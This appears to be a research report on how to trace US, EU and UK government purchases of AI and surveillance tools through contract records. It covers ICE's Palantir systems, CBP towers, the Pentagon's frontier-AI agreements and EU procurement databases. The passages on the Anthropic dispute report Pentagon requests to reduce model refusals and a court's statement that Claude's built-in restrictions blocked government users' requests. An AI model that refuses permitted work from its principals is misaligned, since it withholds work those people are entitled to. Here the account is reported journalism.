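The Clearview figure appears to be the contract's maximum value, rounded up, so a total of the column would combine different kinds of amounts. EFF was also tracking surveillance in general, and a device for unlocking phones may not use AI. The list was soon out of date. EFF published it on 7 January 2026, and the Paragon contract closed on 20 January, according to a federal notice cited by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, an online record of policy changes.

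For spending before 2022, EFF relies on *American Dragnet*, a report by Georgetown Law's privacy centre. The centre estimated that ICE spent $2.8 billion on surveillance, data collection and data sharing from 2008 to 2021. EFF points out that ICE's 2025 budget was ten times that amount, but the budget also pays for officers and detention, so the comparison doesn't show a tenfold rise in surveillance spending.

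*American Dragnet* found that ICE could get driver's licence data on three in four adults and had run face recognition on the licence photos of one in three. Much of this information came from state and local agencies, so a list of ICE's suppliers would not show everything ICE could search.

### Buying data about people

ICE buys much of its personal data from brokers, which combine public records with information from private companies. Its $23 million contract with LexisNexis gives it records on more than 290 million US residents, according to No Tech for ICE.

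In September 2026, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters a larger contract, worth $125 million, for a service that can monitor a million people and flag possible crime or fraud in advance, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *ICE awards contested, controversial surveillance contract to Thomson Reuters*. An earlier contract with the defence company CACI, which ran from September 2020 to March 2025, also required a system that could monitor a million people. ICE committed about $106 million to that contract, which the legal group Democracy Forward obtained through a records request. The capacity requirement doesn't show how many people ICE actually monitored.

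The public notices show how the new contract changed before ICE signed it. More than 50 companies responded when ICE asked in 2025 what the market could offer. ICE then changed its requirements, and in July 2026 it announced it would buy from Thomson Reuters without competition. It withdrew that plan in August, citing industry feedback that it did not publish. In September it reported receiving one offer, from Thomson Reuters. When Wilkinson asked about safeguards against misuse, a Homeland Security spokesperson said the department would not comment on "law enforcement sensitive methods".

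ICE also pays companies to find people's current addresses, a service known as skip tracing. According to an American Immigration Council analysis described by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), ICE has sent contractors tens of thousands of names, and the contractors search databases and use AI to locate the people. No Tech for ICE counts 15 such contracts in 2025, worth over $55 million in total and potentially more than $1 billion.

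ICE has no contract with Flock Safety, but local police have run thousands of searches of Flock's licence plate data for the agency, according to the same summary. The cities hold the purchase records for Flock's cameras.

### Palantir's ImmigrationOS

ImmigrationOS is software for Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people. ICE wanted it to help choose whom to arrest, track people who leave the country on their own and manage deportations from start to finish. The table traces the purchase through the records, separating evidence of interest, purchase, delivery and use.

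| Date | Record | Money | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Addition to Palantir's 2022 case management contract | About $30 million | Purchase of a prototype |
| September 2025 | Second addition to that contract | $29.9 million | Purchase and at least partial delivery |
| February 2026 | Palantir agreement for all of Homeland Security | $0 committed, $1 billion ceiling | Permission to order |
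| May 2026 | One-year order under that agreement | $86.3 million | Purchase, probably including ImmigrationOS |
| August 2026 | Plan to buy more LexisNexis data | Millions | Interest |

The 2022 contract was for Investigative Case Management (ICM), which Palantir runs for ICE's criminal investigators. ICE avoided a competition by adding the new work to that contract. It argued that the need was urgent and that Palantir's system was already connected to the agency's data and had security approval, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. The $30 million covered the first five and a half months of a two-year job, with a prototype due before 25 September 2025.

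On that date ICE added almost the same sum again to renew licences and maintain the system. *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS)*, published by OrangeSlices, reports that ICE's notice described ImmigrationOS as "currently being deployed". This is decent evidence that ERO had received at least part of the software. Executive Gov made a stronger claim, reporting that ERO "currently used" the system according to the same notice.

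The contract in the September notice is also easy to miss in a search. OrangeSlices' copy of the notice gives the order number as 70CTD022FR000170, but USAspending lists it with one more zero, as 70CTD022FR0000170. Searching for the product name may also fail, because the contract's main description still refers only to case management.

Voidly's (2026) copy of the USAspending record shows $150.7 million committed to this contract by April 2026. That figure includes almost four years of ordinary case management, so it is not the price of ImmigrationOS alone. The two additions that name ImmigrationOS total about $60 million. No Tech for ICE says ICE added more than $86 million for new surveillance tools after April 2025, which suggests at least one further addition.

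The contract was due to end on 4 May 2026, and a new Palantir order began the next day. HigherGov (2026), a commercial copy of the record, describes the order as modernising ERO's "enforcement case management system". The description doesn't mention ImmigrationOS, but the supplier, customer and dates are consistent with a follow-on order. The statement of work would be the document to request to check this. The record is also marked "full and open competition", which could mislead because FedScoop's *DHS-built surveillance apparatus to surge in year ahead, documents show* describes the parent agreement as a single award to Palantir. No other company could have competed for an order under it.

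In August, ICE planned to pay LexisNexis millions more for data to feed into a Palantir platform, partly for Enforcement and Removal Operations (ERO), as Cox (2026) reports in *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir*. Cox's reporting doesn't establish that the platform was ImmigrationOS, or that LexisNexis data reached it.

The best evidence of the software's use comes from interviews. People with knowledge of the project told the *Washington Post* anonymously that the software was helping ICE track and deport people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the article as *How Palantir shifted course to play key role in ICE deportations* (2025). Palantir's chief technology officer has said that the system tracks border encounters and applications for asylum and benefits, while the company said it does not track information about undocumented immigrants' US citizen relatives.

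ICE and Homeland Security declined to answer the newspaper's questions about ImmigrationOS. Homeland Security said only that Palantir had been a contractor for 14 years and that the department considers technology that can "meet operational and mission demands". Neither ICE nor Palantir would say how many people the system tracks or whether it has safeguards against mistaken identity.

### ELITE, an app with better evidence of use than of purchase

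ELITE, another Palantir product for ICE, shows officers a map of people they might deport. Unlike with ImmigrationOS, the evidence that ICE uses ELITE is stronger than the contract evidence. Officers' own accounts show that ICE uses it. The contract evidence is indirect and comes mainly from No Tech for ICE's statement that ELITE was among the tools ICE added to Palantir's existing contract.

404 Media published a retyped copy of the user guide in January 2026. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the guide says that ELITE gives each address a confidence score and lets users export lists of targets and view a heat map. It also says that users may need to turn off normal safeguards during "special operations" against predefined groups. The guide shows what the software allows, but it doesn't show how often officers do these things.

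Jesse Franzblau of the National Immigrant Justice Center, whose statement accompanies Shah's, describes court testimony by ICE officers in a case about warrantless arrests in Portland, Oregon. The officers said they used ELITE like Google Maps, to see how many people with an "immigration nexus" might be in an area. Franzblau says this term can mean any past contact with immigration officials, and he argues that such tools lead to arrests based on unreliable information. The testimony supports his account of how officers use the app, but measuring the app's errors would require comparing the addresses it gave with what officers found there.

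ELITE also seems to be widely available. Loftus (2026) reports in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that five ICE officials from different regions said it comes standard on deportation officers' phones. One recently hired officer said staff could open it before their background checks were complete. Homeland Security and Palantir did not respond to Loftus's requests for comment.

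The department never published a privacy impact assessment for ELITE, though the law generally requires one. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former senior Homeland Security official, told Loftus that the app had not gone through the usual process for preventing abuse. Officials could conceivably have written an assessment and kept it internal. Published assessments have become rarer overall. FedScoop counted 24 from 2024 in the sections it checked, eight from 2025 and none from the first months of 2026. A partial shutdown of the department that began in February 2026 may partly explain the last figure.

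### ERO ONE and other plans

In September 2026, ICE published a forecast and a draft statement of work for a unit called ERO ONE, short for Enforcement and Removal Operations Overwatch and National Security Enforcement. ICE expects to spend more than $100 million on contractors who would research people and map their relationships. *ICE Forecasts $100M Intelligence Analyst Support Requirement* (Smith, 2026) reported the forecast on 14 September, months before ICE planned to invite offers.

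The draft is far more specific than most award records. Wriston and Chapin (2026) report in *ICE plans intel units in every field office to research immigrants* that the draft calls for 142 analysts with top secret clearances. The analysts would use classified and unclassified sources to write threat assessments, draw network diagrams and prepare background research for enforcement operations. The draft repeatedly bars contractors from choosing targets or deciding whether officers take action.

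Manríquez (2026), in *ICE Is Building a Spy Shop. Here's the Blueprint*, counts 94 posts in 24 field offices and another 48 across headquarters and three national centres, which matches the total of 142. Stanley (2026), in *$100 Million ICE "Intelligence" Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency*, gives 142 in one passage and 172 in another, so 172 is probably a mistake.

ERO ONE is mainly a plan to hire people. The forecast end date is February 2032, about five years after the expected award. Over that period, $100 million comes to about $140,000 a year per analyst, which would leave little for software. Stanley, of the American Civil Liberties Union, expects the analysts to use AI to search large collections of data. This is a reasonable guess, but the tasks he quotes from the draft do not specify AI.

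He objects mainly to the network analysis, which he argues would spread suspicion from one person to everyone they know. He also told The American Prospect that the plan looked like "the construction of an internal spying agency", in an article that Portside republished as *ICE Planning $100 Million 'Nightmare' Domestic Spy Program* (2026). The documents do not name the data sources that analysts would search, so it is unclear from either his objection or ICE's limits on contractors how far the research would reach.

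ICE expected to issue the formal solicitation on 10 December 2026 and make an award between January and March 2027. Until then it can change the number of analysts, the price or the plan itself. A newer, larger plan mentions AI directly. Rahman and Gooding report in *ICE Eyes Major Nationwide Expansion With Up to 1,500 Analysts* that ICE is considering up to 1,500 contract analysts for its criminal investigations branch, including specialists in biometrics and "agentic AI".

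Forecasts from the rest of Homeland Security also gave early signs of what it wanted in 2026. FedScoop found plans for:

- an AI-enhanced surveillance data platform, for $10 million to $20 million
- better mobile surveillance, for up to $50 million
- a modular mobile surveillance system, for more than $100 million

A forecast doesn't commit the department to anything, although FedScoop wrote that the department "will spend" the money on the data platform. The price bands are also too wide for their total to be useful.

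An agency may continue a project after cancelling the competition for it. In October 2026, ICE scrapped a $5 million to $10 million competition for a system that tracks visa screening. It decided to move the system onto Palantir's Foundry platform, according to *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026). ICE's published justification gave no price or schedule. Someone following only the original solicitation would see the cancellation and might conclude that the work had ended, even though ICE had chosen a supplier.

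### Border towers and drones

CBP's towers use machine learning to scan the border and pick out people or objects that may interest agents. The campaign group No Tech for ICE says some are up to 140 feet tall and can identify people seven miles away, and that CBP plans to install 1,500 more in the next few years. Independent tests would be better evidence of how well the towers work.

The spending is easier to follow. Anduril's $363.4 million for the first half of 2026 and a $60 million award in July total about $423 million in seven months, if both figures measure the same thing. The USAspending link that Knepp and colleagues provide shows that the July award is an order (70B02C26F00000480) under an indefinite-delivery contract from fiscal year 2020 (70B02C20D00000019). A search for new tower solicitations in 2026 could therefore miss the award.

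An order shows that CBP committed money for towers, but not how many are standing or switched on. Maintenance logs and alert records could show whether the towers work and how often agents respond to alerts. An arrest that follows an alert would still need checking, because agents might have found the person by other means.

CBP also has around 500 small drones, from companies including Skydio and Red Cat, according to No Tech for ICE. Some can supposedly detect people from 7.5 miles away and identify them from one mile. According to the summary, CBP and ICE used drones to watch protests in Chicago and Los Angeles. That would be evidence that the agencies used drones in general, but not that software identified anyone in the crowd.

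### What followed from disclosure

The disclosures led to considerable political and legal pressure. Democrats wrote to Homeland Security about Paragon's spyware in October 2025, and about Paragon and Penlink in February 2026. On 14 July 2026, contributors to *The Tech Behind ICE* spoke at a "shadow hearing" held by Democratic members of Congress, an unofficial event that could not compel officials to testify. Republican committee leaders did not answer FedScoop's questions about oversight. In June 2026, Congress gave ICE and CBP another $70 billion, according to Franzblau.

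In February 2026, the department's inspector general began an audit that covers the department's handling of biometric and personal data. Access to records then became an obstacle. The inspector general told lawmakers that the department had "systematically obstructed" his office's work, according to FedScoop.

Legal groups sued for records about Cellebrite and Paragon after ICE and CBP failed to release them, according to Center for Constitutional Rights' *Legal Groups Sue Trump Administration to Uncover Use of Israeli Spyware Tools*. ICE had given only a vague public explanation of its Cellebrite purchase, according to Reason's *ICE Doesn't Want You To Know Why* (2025). Cellebrite denies that its products are spyware and says that customers use them lawfully and with a warrant. Illinois and Chicago filed a separate lawsuit in January 2026. According to Franzblau, their complaint alleges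 that agents used the face recognition app Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times in the field.

Palantir has faced pressure from investors and former staff. In February 2026 New York City's comptroller, a trustee for pension funds that own Palantir shares, asked the company's board to commission an independent review of the human rights risks of its Homeland Security contracts. Thirteen former employees had earlier accused Palantir's leaders of helping to normalise authoritarianism. Palantir told Amnesty International in July 2025 that it took human rights risks seriously but was "not an oversight authority" for the government. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told *Wired* that he had withdrawn products over breaches of the company's code of conduct, but denied that its immigration software was one of those cases.

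It is hard to find a contract that ICE clearly cancelled because of public criticism. The Paragon contract ended three months after the first letter from Democrats, but a contract can end simply because the work is finished. The best-documented reversal is ICE's withdrawal of the no-bid Thomson Reuters deal, but ICE said it was responding to industry, and Thomson Reuters had the contract a month later.

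## What the records show about US military AI

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed AI agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. A FOIA lawsuit later forced it to release hundreds of pages of the contract documents. Exemptions and delays hide much military spending, so the public record of these purchases is unusually full.

### The announcement and the award records

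OpenAI's agreement came in mid-June. The other three followed on 14 July, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps for the user. The office named no products, users or conditions. Google said it would supply AI agents, access to its US infrastructure and chips for training models, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*.

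The announcement also said that CDAO was already giving military commands access to generative AI through an Army system run by the company Ask Sage. It was supplying more models inside other software, including Palantir's Maven Smart System. The military was therefore using generative AI models before it signed most of these agreements, and some of those models came through other companies.

Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon had committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1 percent of the contract's ceiling. The same amount appears in the award records under a different label.

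| Company in the record | Agreement number | Announced ceiling | Potential value in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Public Sector | HQ08832590012 | $200 million | $1,999,999 |
| Google Public Sector | HQ08832590013 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| Anthropic | HQ08832590014 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |
| AIQ Phase | HQ08832590015 | $200 million | $1,999,998 |

The last column totals about $8 million, while the announced ceilings total $800 million. Officials seem to have entered the amount already committed as the maximum the Pentagon could spend. Database ceilings usually make military AI look more expensive than it is, but here they make it look less expensive.

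The descriptions are also short. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*, a commercial copy of Anthropic's record, describes the work only as "Frontier AI Anthropic prototype". It gives an end date of July 2027, which fits the two-year agreement Anthropic announced. However, the Pentagon's contract notice on the same page gives an estimated completion date of July 2026. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* has an equally brief description of Google's agreement.

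A search for "xAI" would probably miss the company's agreement. The fourth record, HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590015*, lists a San Francisco company, AIQ Phase LLC, and doesn't mention xAI or its model, Grok. The agreement is probably xAI's, because its number directly follows that of Anthropic's agreement and the two have the same date and terms. A company registration linking AIQ Phase to xAI would confirm this.

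Even members of Congress lacked basic information. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon what xAI's full scope of work was and how its contract differed from the others (Office of Senator Warren, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, 2025).

The records also didn't reveal much about how the work developed. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a copy from about June 2026 of the record for OpenAI's $200 million agreement, shows that the Pentagon had extended the agreement by a year and raised its potential value by one dollar. Total obligations were still about $2 million. In October 2025, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for "AI platform training" under a separate agreement, according to HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001*. Someone tracking only the $200 million agreement would have missed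 this larger commitment.

### What the contract papers added

In September 2026, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* described more than 400 pages about the four agreements, many of them heavily redacted. The news site had obtained them through a FOIA lawsuit, with help from the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

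The purpose is much more explicit in the papers than in the award records. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The planned uses included combat, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon now runs AI tools based on these prototypes across its classified networks.

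All four agreements also provide for the Pentagon and the companies to share information with each other. The Pentagon could give the companies test data, briefings on military operations and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies would comment on those plans and brief officials on how well their models performed and what future models might do. Google would also brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from the companies would join officials in tabletop exercises that simulate real situations.

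Another provision calls for the companies to forecast the risks of their own future models. The contracts' stated reason is that AI companies know what is coming next and can help the military avoid surprises. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and that independent assessments would serve the public better. Her objection is strongest if the Pentagon relies on the forecasts to decide whether a system is safe to use. The published passages describe the forecasts as advice and don't show how much weight officials give them.

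An amended OpenAI contract, dated 27 February 2026, provides for company engineers to work inside the military and help staff use its AI. They can go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, which are the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare. This clause is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted hands-on help near operations. A researcher would need travel records, staffing lists or invoices to show that engineers went.

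The government blacked out the deliverables it had added to the agreements as the work went on, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February amendment. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but their contracts may still have one. The government had not yet handed over the other companies' documents on classified networks.

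Two of the released documents indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to make its model refuse military requests less often. The Pentagon and OpenAI both said that these were drafts released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. The drafts are evidence of what the Pentagon wanted at some point, but not of what OpenAI agreed to. Outsiders can't check the denial because so much of the final text is blacked out. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement bars mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

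### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

Those are close to the limits that ended Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. Much of the public evidence about the dispute comes from court papers. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. A search for payments to Anthropic would have missed this use, which began four months before the July agreement.

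The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court found that these prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

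In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon asked for permission to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over the military. In January 2026, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept that language.

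Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. The amended OpenAI contract has the same date, so the Pentagon had arranged for another supplier by the deadline, although OpenAI's chief executive called the deal "definitely rushed".

The Intercept's papers don't show whether OpenAI obtained limits that the Pentagon had refused Anthropic, because the section most likely to contain the answer is blacked out. Google's terms are a little clearer. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that Google agreed to let its technology be used for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. The agreement states that the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate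 human oversight, but experts said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google must also remove technical safeguards that block lawful government uses. The draft papers included a similar request to OpenAI, so the Pentagon probably did want to reduce refusals. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, but warned that unpublished parts of the contract could weaken that guarantee.

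Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had cancelled Anthropic's $200 million contract. Anthropic probably stood to lose much less than that, since the award record shows that the Pentagon had committed only about $2 million when it signed. The wider ban was more serious for Anthropic because it also affected the companies that supplied Claude to the military.

Two courts have since reached nearly opposite conclusions under different supply chain laws. On 27 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The court described the evidence for a security risk as a four-page memo, and noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on the company's newer model, Mythos. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

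On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on regulation. The judges also wrote that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

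The California court's finding that the limits were purely contractual need not conflict with this, because it concerned the usage policy, not the model's training. The court also discussed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Claude's refusals at one agency may therefore be weak evidence of how another agency's version behaves, and an award record is unlikely to show which version an agency bought.

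On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. For now, the label bars the military and its contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon may already have finished replacing Claude, since Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the move was nearly complete.

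### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System is Palantir software that combines data from the military's sources and offers AI tools for analysing it. It grew out of Project Maven, the drone footage programme that Google left in 2018. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced a contract for the software worth up to $480 million. A year later it raised the contract's ceiling by $795 million, to about $1.275 billion through 2029.

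*The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center for Justice report, describes a plan to raise spending to nearly $1.3 billion, almost three times the original budget. The $1.3 billion figure appears to refer to this ceiling. The increase suggests that officials expected much more demand, but as with Palantir's Army agreement, money is committed through orders.

The orders are also the best place to look for users. If Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, paid for an order, that would be good evidence that it wanted access. But if a central office bought licences for everyone, the record would name only that office.

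Evidence of use comes mostly from sources other than contract and spending records. Toh and Ayoub report that the Army has used Palantir's Maven Smart System to view the battlefield and choose potential targets, and that combatant commands have expanded their use of it. They also report that the military has used tools developed under Maven to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. Those tools could include software from several companies, so this doesn't show that Palantir's system was used in all four countries.

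Maven takes in phone locations, social media and radar as well as drone video. The military may buy some of this data separately. The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, has bought smartphone location data. A contract with a data broker could therefore be relevant to Maven even if it mentions neither Maven nor AI.

### Larger totals and the defence budget

Estimates of the technology industry's military income depend on records with large gaps. In *How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex*, a report for Brown University's Costs of War project, González estimates that US military and intelligence agencies awarded Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) at least $28 billion from 2018 to 2022.

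This figure appears in the report's summary as "one estimate", with no explanation of how it was made or whether "awarded" means money committed or contract ceilings. Those could give very different totals. The ceiling of Microsoft's agreement for Army augmented reality headsets alone equals more than three quarters of the estimate, but the Army committed only a small part of that amount.

González argues that the true figure is probably much higher than $28 billion because many of the largest known contracts are classified and missing from public databases, and because technology companies also get large subcontracts through little-known intermediaries. Both gaps exist, and the subcontracts found for Project Maven are evidence of the second. Including the missing contracts would raise the total, but if it counts unused contract ceilings, removing those would lower it. Without knowing how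 the total was calculated, readers cannot tell which effect is larger. The $28 billion also includes spending on things other than AI.

Toh and Ayoub give an even larger figure, suggesting that AI-related programmes for autonomous systems, surveillance and intelligence analysis could cost more than $75 billion. Their first four examples, the headsets, Palantir's $10 billion Army agreement, the Air Force's autonomous aircraft and the Golden Dome missile shield, add up to about $66 billion. The headsets account for a third of that sum, although the Army has since moved the project to the weapons company Anduril because Microsoft did not produce an effective prototype. The examples mix contract ceilings, a spending forecast and money from Congress, so the result is better read as a rough indication of ambition than as a forecast.

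Budget documents can fill some of the gaps in contract data. Each year the Pentagon sends Congress books that describe its programmes, with past spending, the new request and often forecasts for later years. These books can also help trace an award to the programme that funded it. According to the notices for the four 2025 agreements, the first payments came from that year's research funds, so the research volumes are the place to look.

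A budget line can name AI, or AI can be one component of a weapon that the line describes.

| Programme | Amount | How AI appears |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Ceiling of about $1.3 billion for the Smart System through 2029 | A named programme with its own funding |
| Autonomous systems | $13.4 billion requested for 2026 | A named category, but it also pays for drones and weapons |
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | $8.9 billion forecast for 2025 to 2029 | Inside an aircraft programme |
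| Golden Dome | $25 billion from Congress | Inside a missile defence programme |

The $13.4 billion overstates spending on AI in autonomous systems, because most of a drone is not AI. It also understates total military spending on AI, because it leaves out uses such as predicting repairs and automating office work. Even a complete list of budget lines would not reveal every AI model the military uses. In January 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million contest for software to direct drone swarms. One successful team, led by Applied Intuition, planned to use an OpenAI model to turn commanders' spoken orders into instructions for machines. Someone reading the budget would see money for drones but no sign of OpenAI's role.

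Toh and Ayoub cite a report that the military's unclassified spending alone covered more than 800 AI projects in 2023.

### Testing the records against the Iran strikes

In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Central Command had used Anthropic's model in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", despite Hegseth's ban. The Intercept repeated the report in its article on the contracts. Comparing each part of the Journal's report with earlier contract records gives a sense of what such records can reveal in advance.

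| Part of the report | Could contract records have shown it in advance? |
|---|---|
| The military had bought AI from Anthropic | Yes, from the July 2025 announcement and the award record |
| The purchase was partly for combat | Yes, because the contract notice mentioned "warfighting and enterprise domains" |
| Central Command had access to Claude | Only in part, because the Pentagon had said commands were getting generative AI but had not named the models |
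| Staff used Claude to help identify targets | No, although there was evidence that Maven's tools did this |
| Claude played a part in these strikes | No |
| The military kept using it after the ban | No, and a cancelled contract would have suggested the opposite |

As the last row suggests, use may continue after a contract ends. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while the military moved to other models, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The military also had access to Claude through partner platforms, whose contracts might not have mentioned Anthropic. Usage logs from those platforms could show what happened, but any from combat operations are likely to be classified.

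Anthropic itself may not know whether its tools played a part in a US airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg News asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, he said he did not know.

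## Tracking purchases in the European Union and the United Kingdom

European governments buy some of the same AI as the United States, often from the same companies, but they publish different records. Anyone can download EU procurement notices without an account, and a British law in force since February 2025 requires public bodies to put the text of large contracts online. Small purchases are harder to find than in the United States, because US agencies generally report purchases above $15,000, while EU rules require notices only for purchases of at least €140,000.

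### Searching Tenders Electronic Daily

Tenders Electronic Daily (TED) is the EU's official site for procurement notices. According to TED's *European public procurement*, public bodies publish contracts worth about €815 billion there each year, and more than 3,000 notices appear every working day. EU institutions also use the site. British public bodies stopped publishing new purchases there at the start of 2021.

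EU and British rules require a full public notice only for purchases above certain values. *PPN 023* (2025), a government policy note, gives the British thresholds for purchases begun since 1 January 2026.

| Type of purchase | EU threshold, 2026–27 | British threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services for central government | €140,000 | £135,018 |
| Goods and services for regional and local bodies | €216,000 | £207,720 |
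| Defence and security goods and services | €432,000 | £415,440 |
| Building works | €5,404,000 | £5,193,000 |

An EU city that buys a €90,000 video analysis system may announce it only on a national or local site, because the contract is below the threshold for publishing a notice EU-wide. British thresholds include VAT, unlike the EU's.

For most larger purchases, a competition notice invites offers and a contract award notice later names the winner. Buyers can also use TED to publish plans, announce a direct award in advance or report a change to a contract. All of these notices are worth searching because a direct award has no competition notice.

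Each notice has a product code from the Common Procurement Vocabulary. The codes form a hierarchy, and 48000000 is the top code for software packages and information systems. The vocabulary dates from 2008 and has no code for AI, so researchers also need to search the text. Buyers write the full notice in their own language, so a search for "facial recognition" may miss a German notice for *Gesichtserkennung*.

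For larger projects, TED's *Search API* accepts detailed queries and offers bulk downloads without a login. TED's *Developers' corner for reusers* explains how to download every notice for a given day or month in one file. A smaller CSV version has only the most important fields. TED introduced new electronic forms in November 2022, so a program that also covers earlier years has to read both formats.

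TED doesn't normally include the contract itself or the payments made under it. Buyers also don't have to publish an award notice for each order under a framework agreement, the European equivalent of an indefinite-delivery contract. Buyers can withhold details of an award if publishing them would impede law enforcement or harm a company's legitimate commercial interests. National sites sometimes fill these gaps. In Slovakia, for example, most public contracts since 2011 have taken effect only after being published.

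Frontex, the EU's border agency, also publishes its larger purchases on TED. In 2020 it awarded two contracts for surveillance drones over the Mediterranean, each worth up to €50 million. One went to Airbus, working with Israel Aerospace Industries, and the other to the Israeli company Elbit Systems. The award records show the suppliers and the maximum values, but finding out what the drones did required other evidence.

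In *Airborne Complicity* (2022), Human Rights Watch and the research group Border Forensics used the tracking signals that aircraft broadcast to reconstruct the flights of a Frontex drone based in Malta, then compared the flights with records of boats stopped by Libyan forces. Libyan forces tended to stop more boats on days when the drone flew for longer. The flight tracks are strong evidence that the drone was used, but the link with interceptions is weaker evidence of its effect, since good weather could increase both flights and crossings. Frontex says that its surveillance helps to save lives. The study did not examine any AI that might analyse the drone's video. The archive of Statewatch, a group that monitors EU policing and border policy, is worth checking for tender papers and internal documents on such systems.

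### Find a Tender and the Open Contracting format

Britain's main procurement site is Find a Tender. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *United Kingdom*, since 24 February 2025 it has carried notices for new purchases above and below the thresholds, except smaller Scottish ones. For purchases begun earlier, it has only notices for those above the thresholds. Many notices for smaller purchases are on an older site, Contracts Finder.

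Both sites offer data in the Open Contracting Data Standard, a format that governments in many countries use. The standard gives each buying process a single identifier, which is its most useful feature for tracking. If a police force invites offers for face recognition, picks a supplier and later extends the contract, the notices for all three steps should have the same identifier. A researcher can therefore skip much of the matching that US records require.

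According to *Open contracting*, the government's guide to the data, the identifiers for buyers and suppliers on Find a Tender are unique only within one release (the data for a single notice). A supplier's Companies House number is therefore a safer way to link its contracts when adding them up.

The notices are numbered by their place in the process. UK4 is a tender notice, UK5 is a transparency notice announcing a direct award, UK6 is an award notice and UK7 is a contract details notice. *Module 2*, part of the official guidance, explains that the new notices also cover how a contract is managed after it is signed.

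Public bodies must normally publish the text of contracts worth more than £5 million within 90 days of signing, and they must set performance indicators for most of these contracts. *New legislative requirements under the Procurement Act 2023*, official guidance from March 2026, explains that ministers are adding duties to publish information about payments. Payment data could help show whether a supplier delivered an AI system, which the earlier notices can't do.

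### Exemptions for defence and national security

Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. It also lets governments depart from EU rules to protect those interests in the production and trade of arms. The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly and expects governments to show why they need it. An army could more easily justify using it for missile guidance software than for a chatbot that drafts letters.

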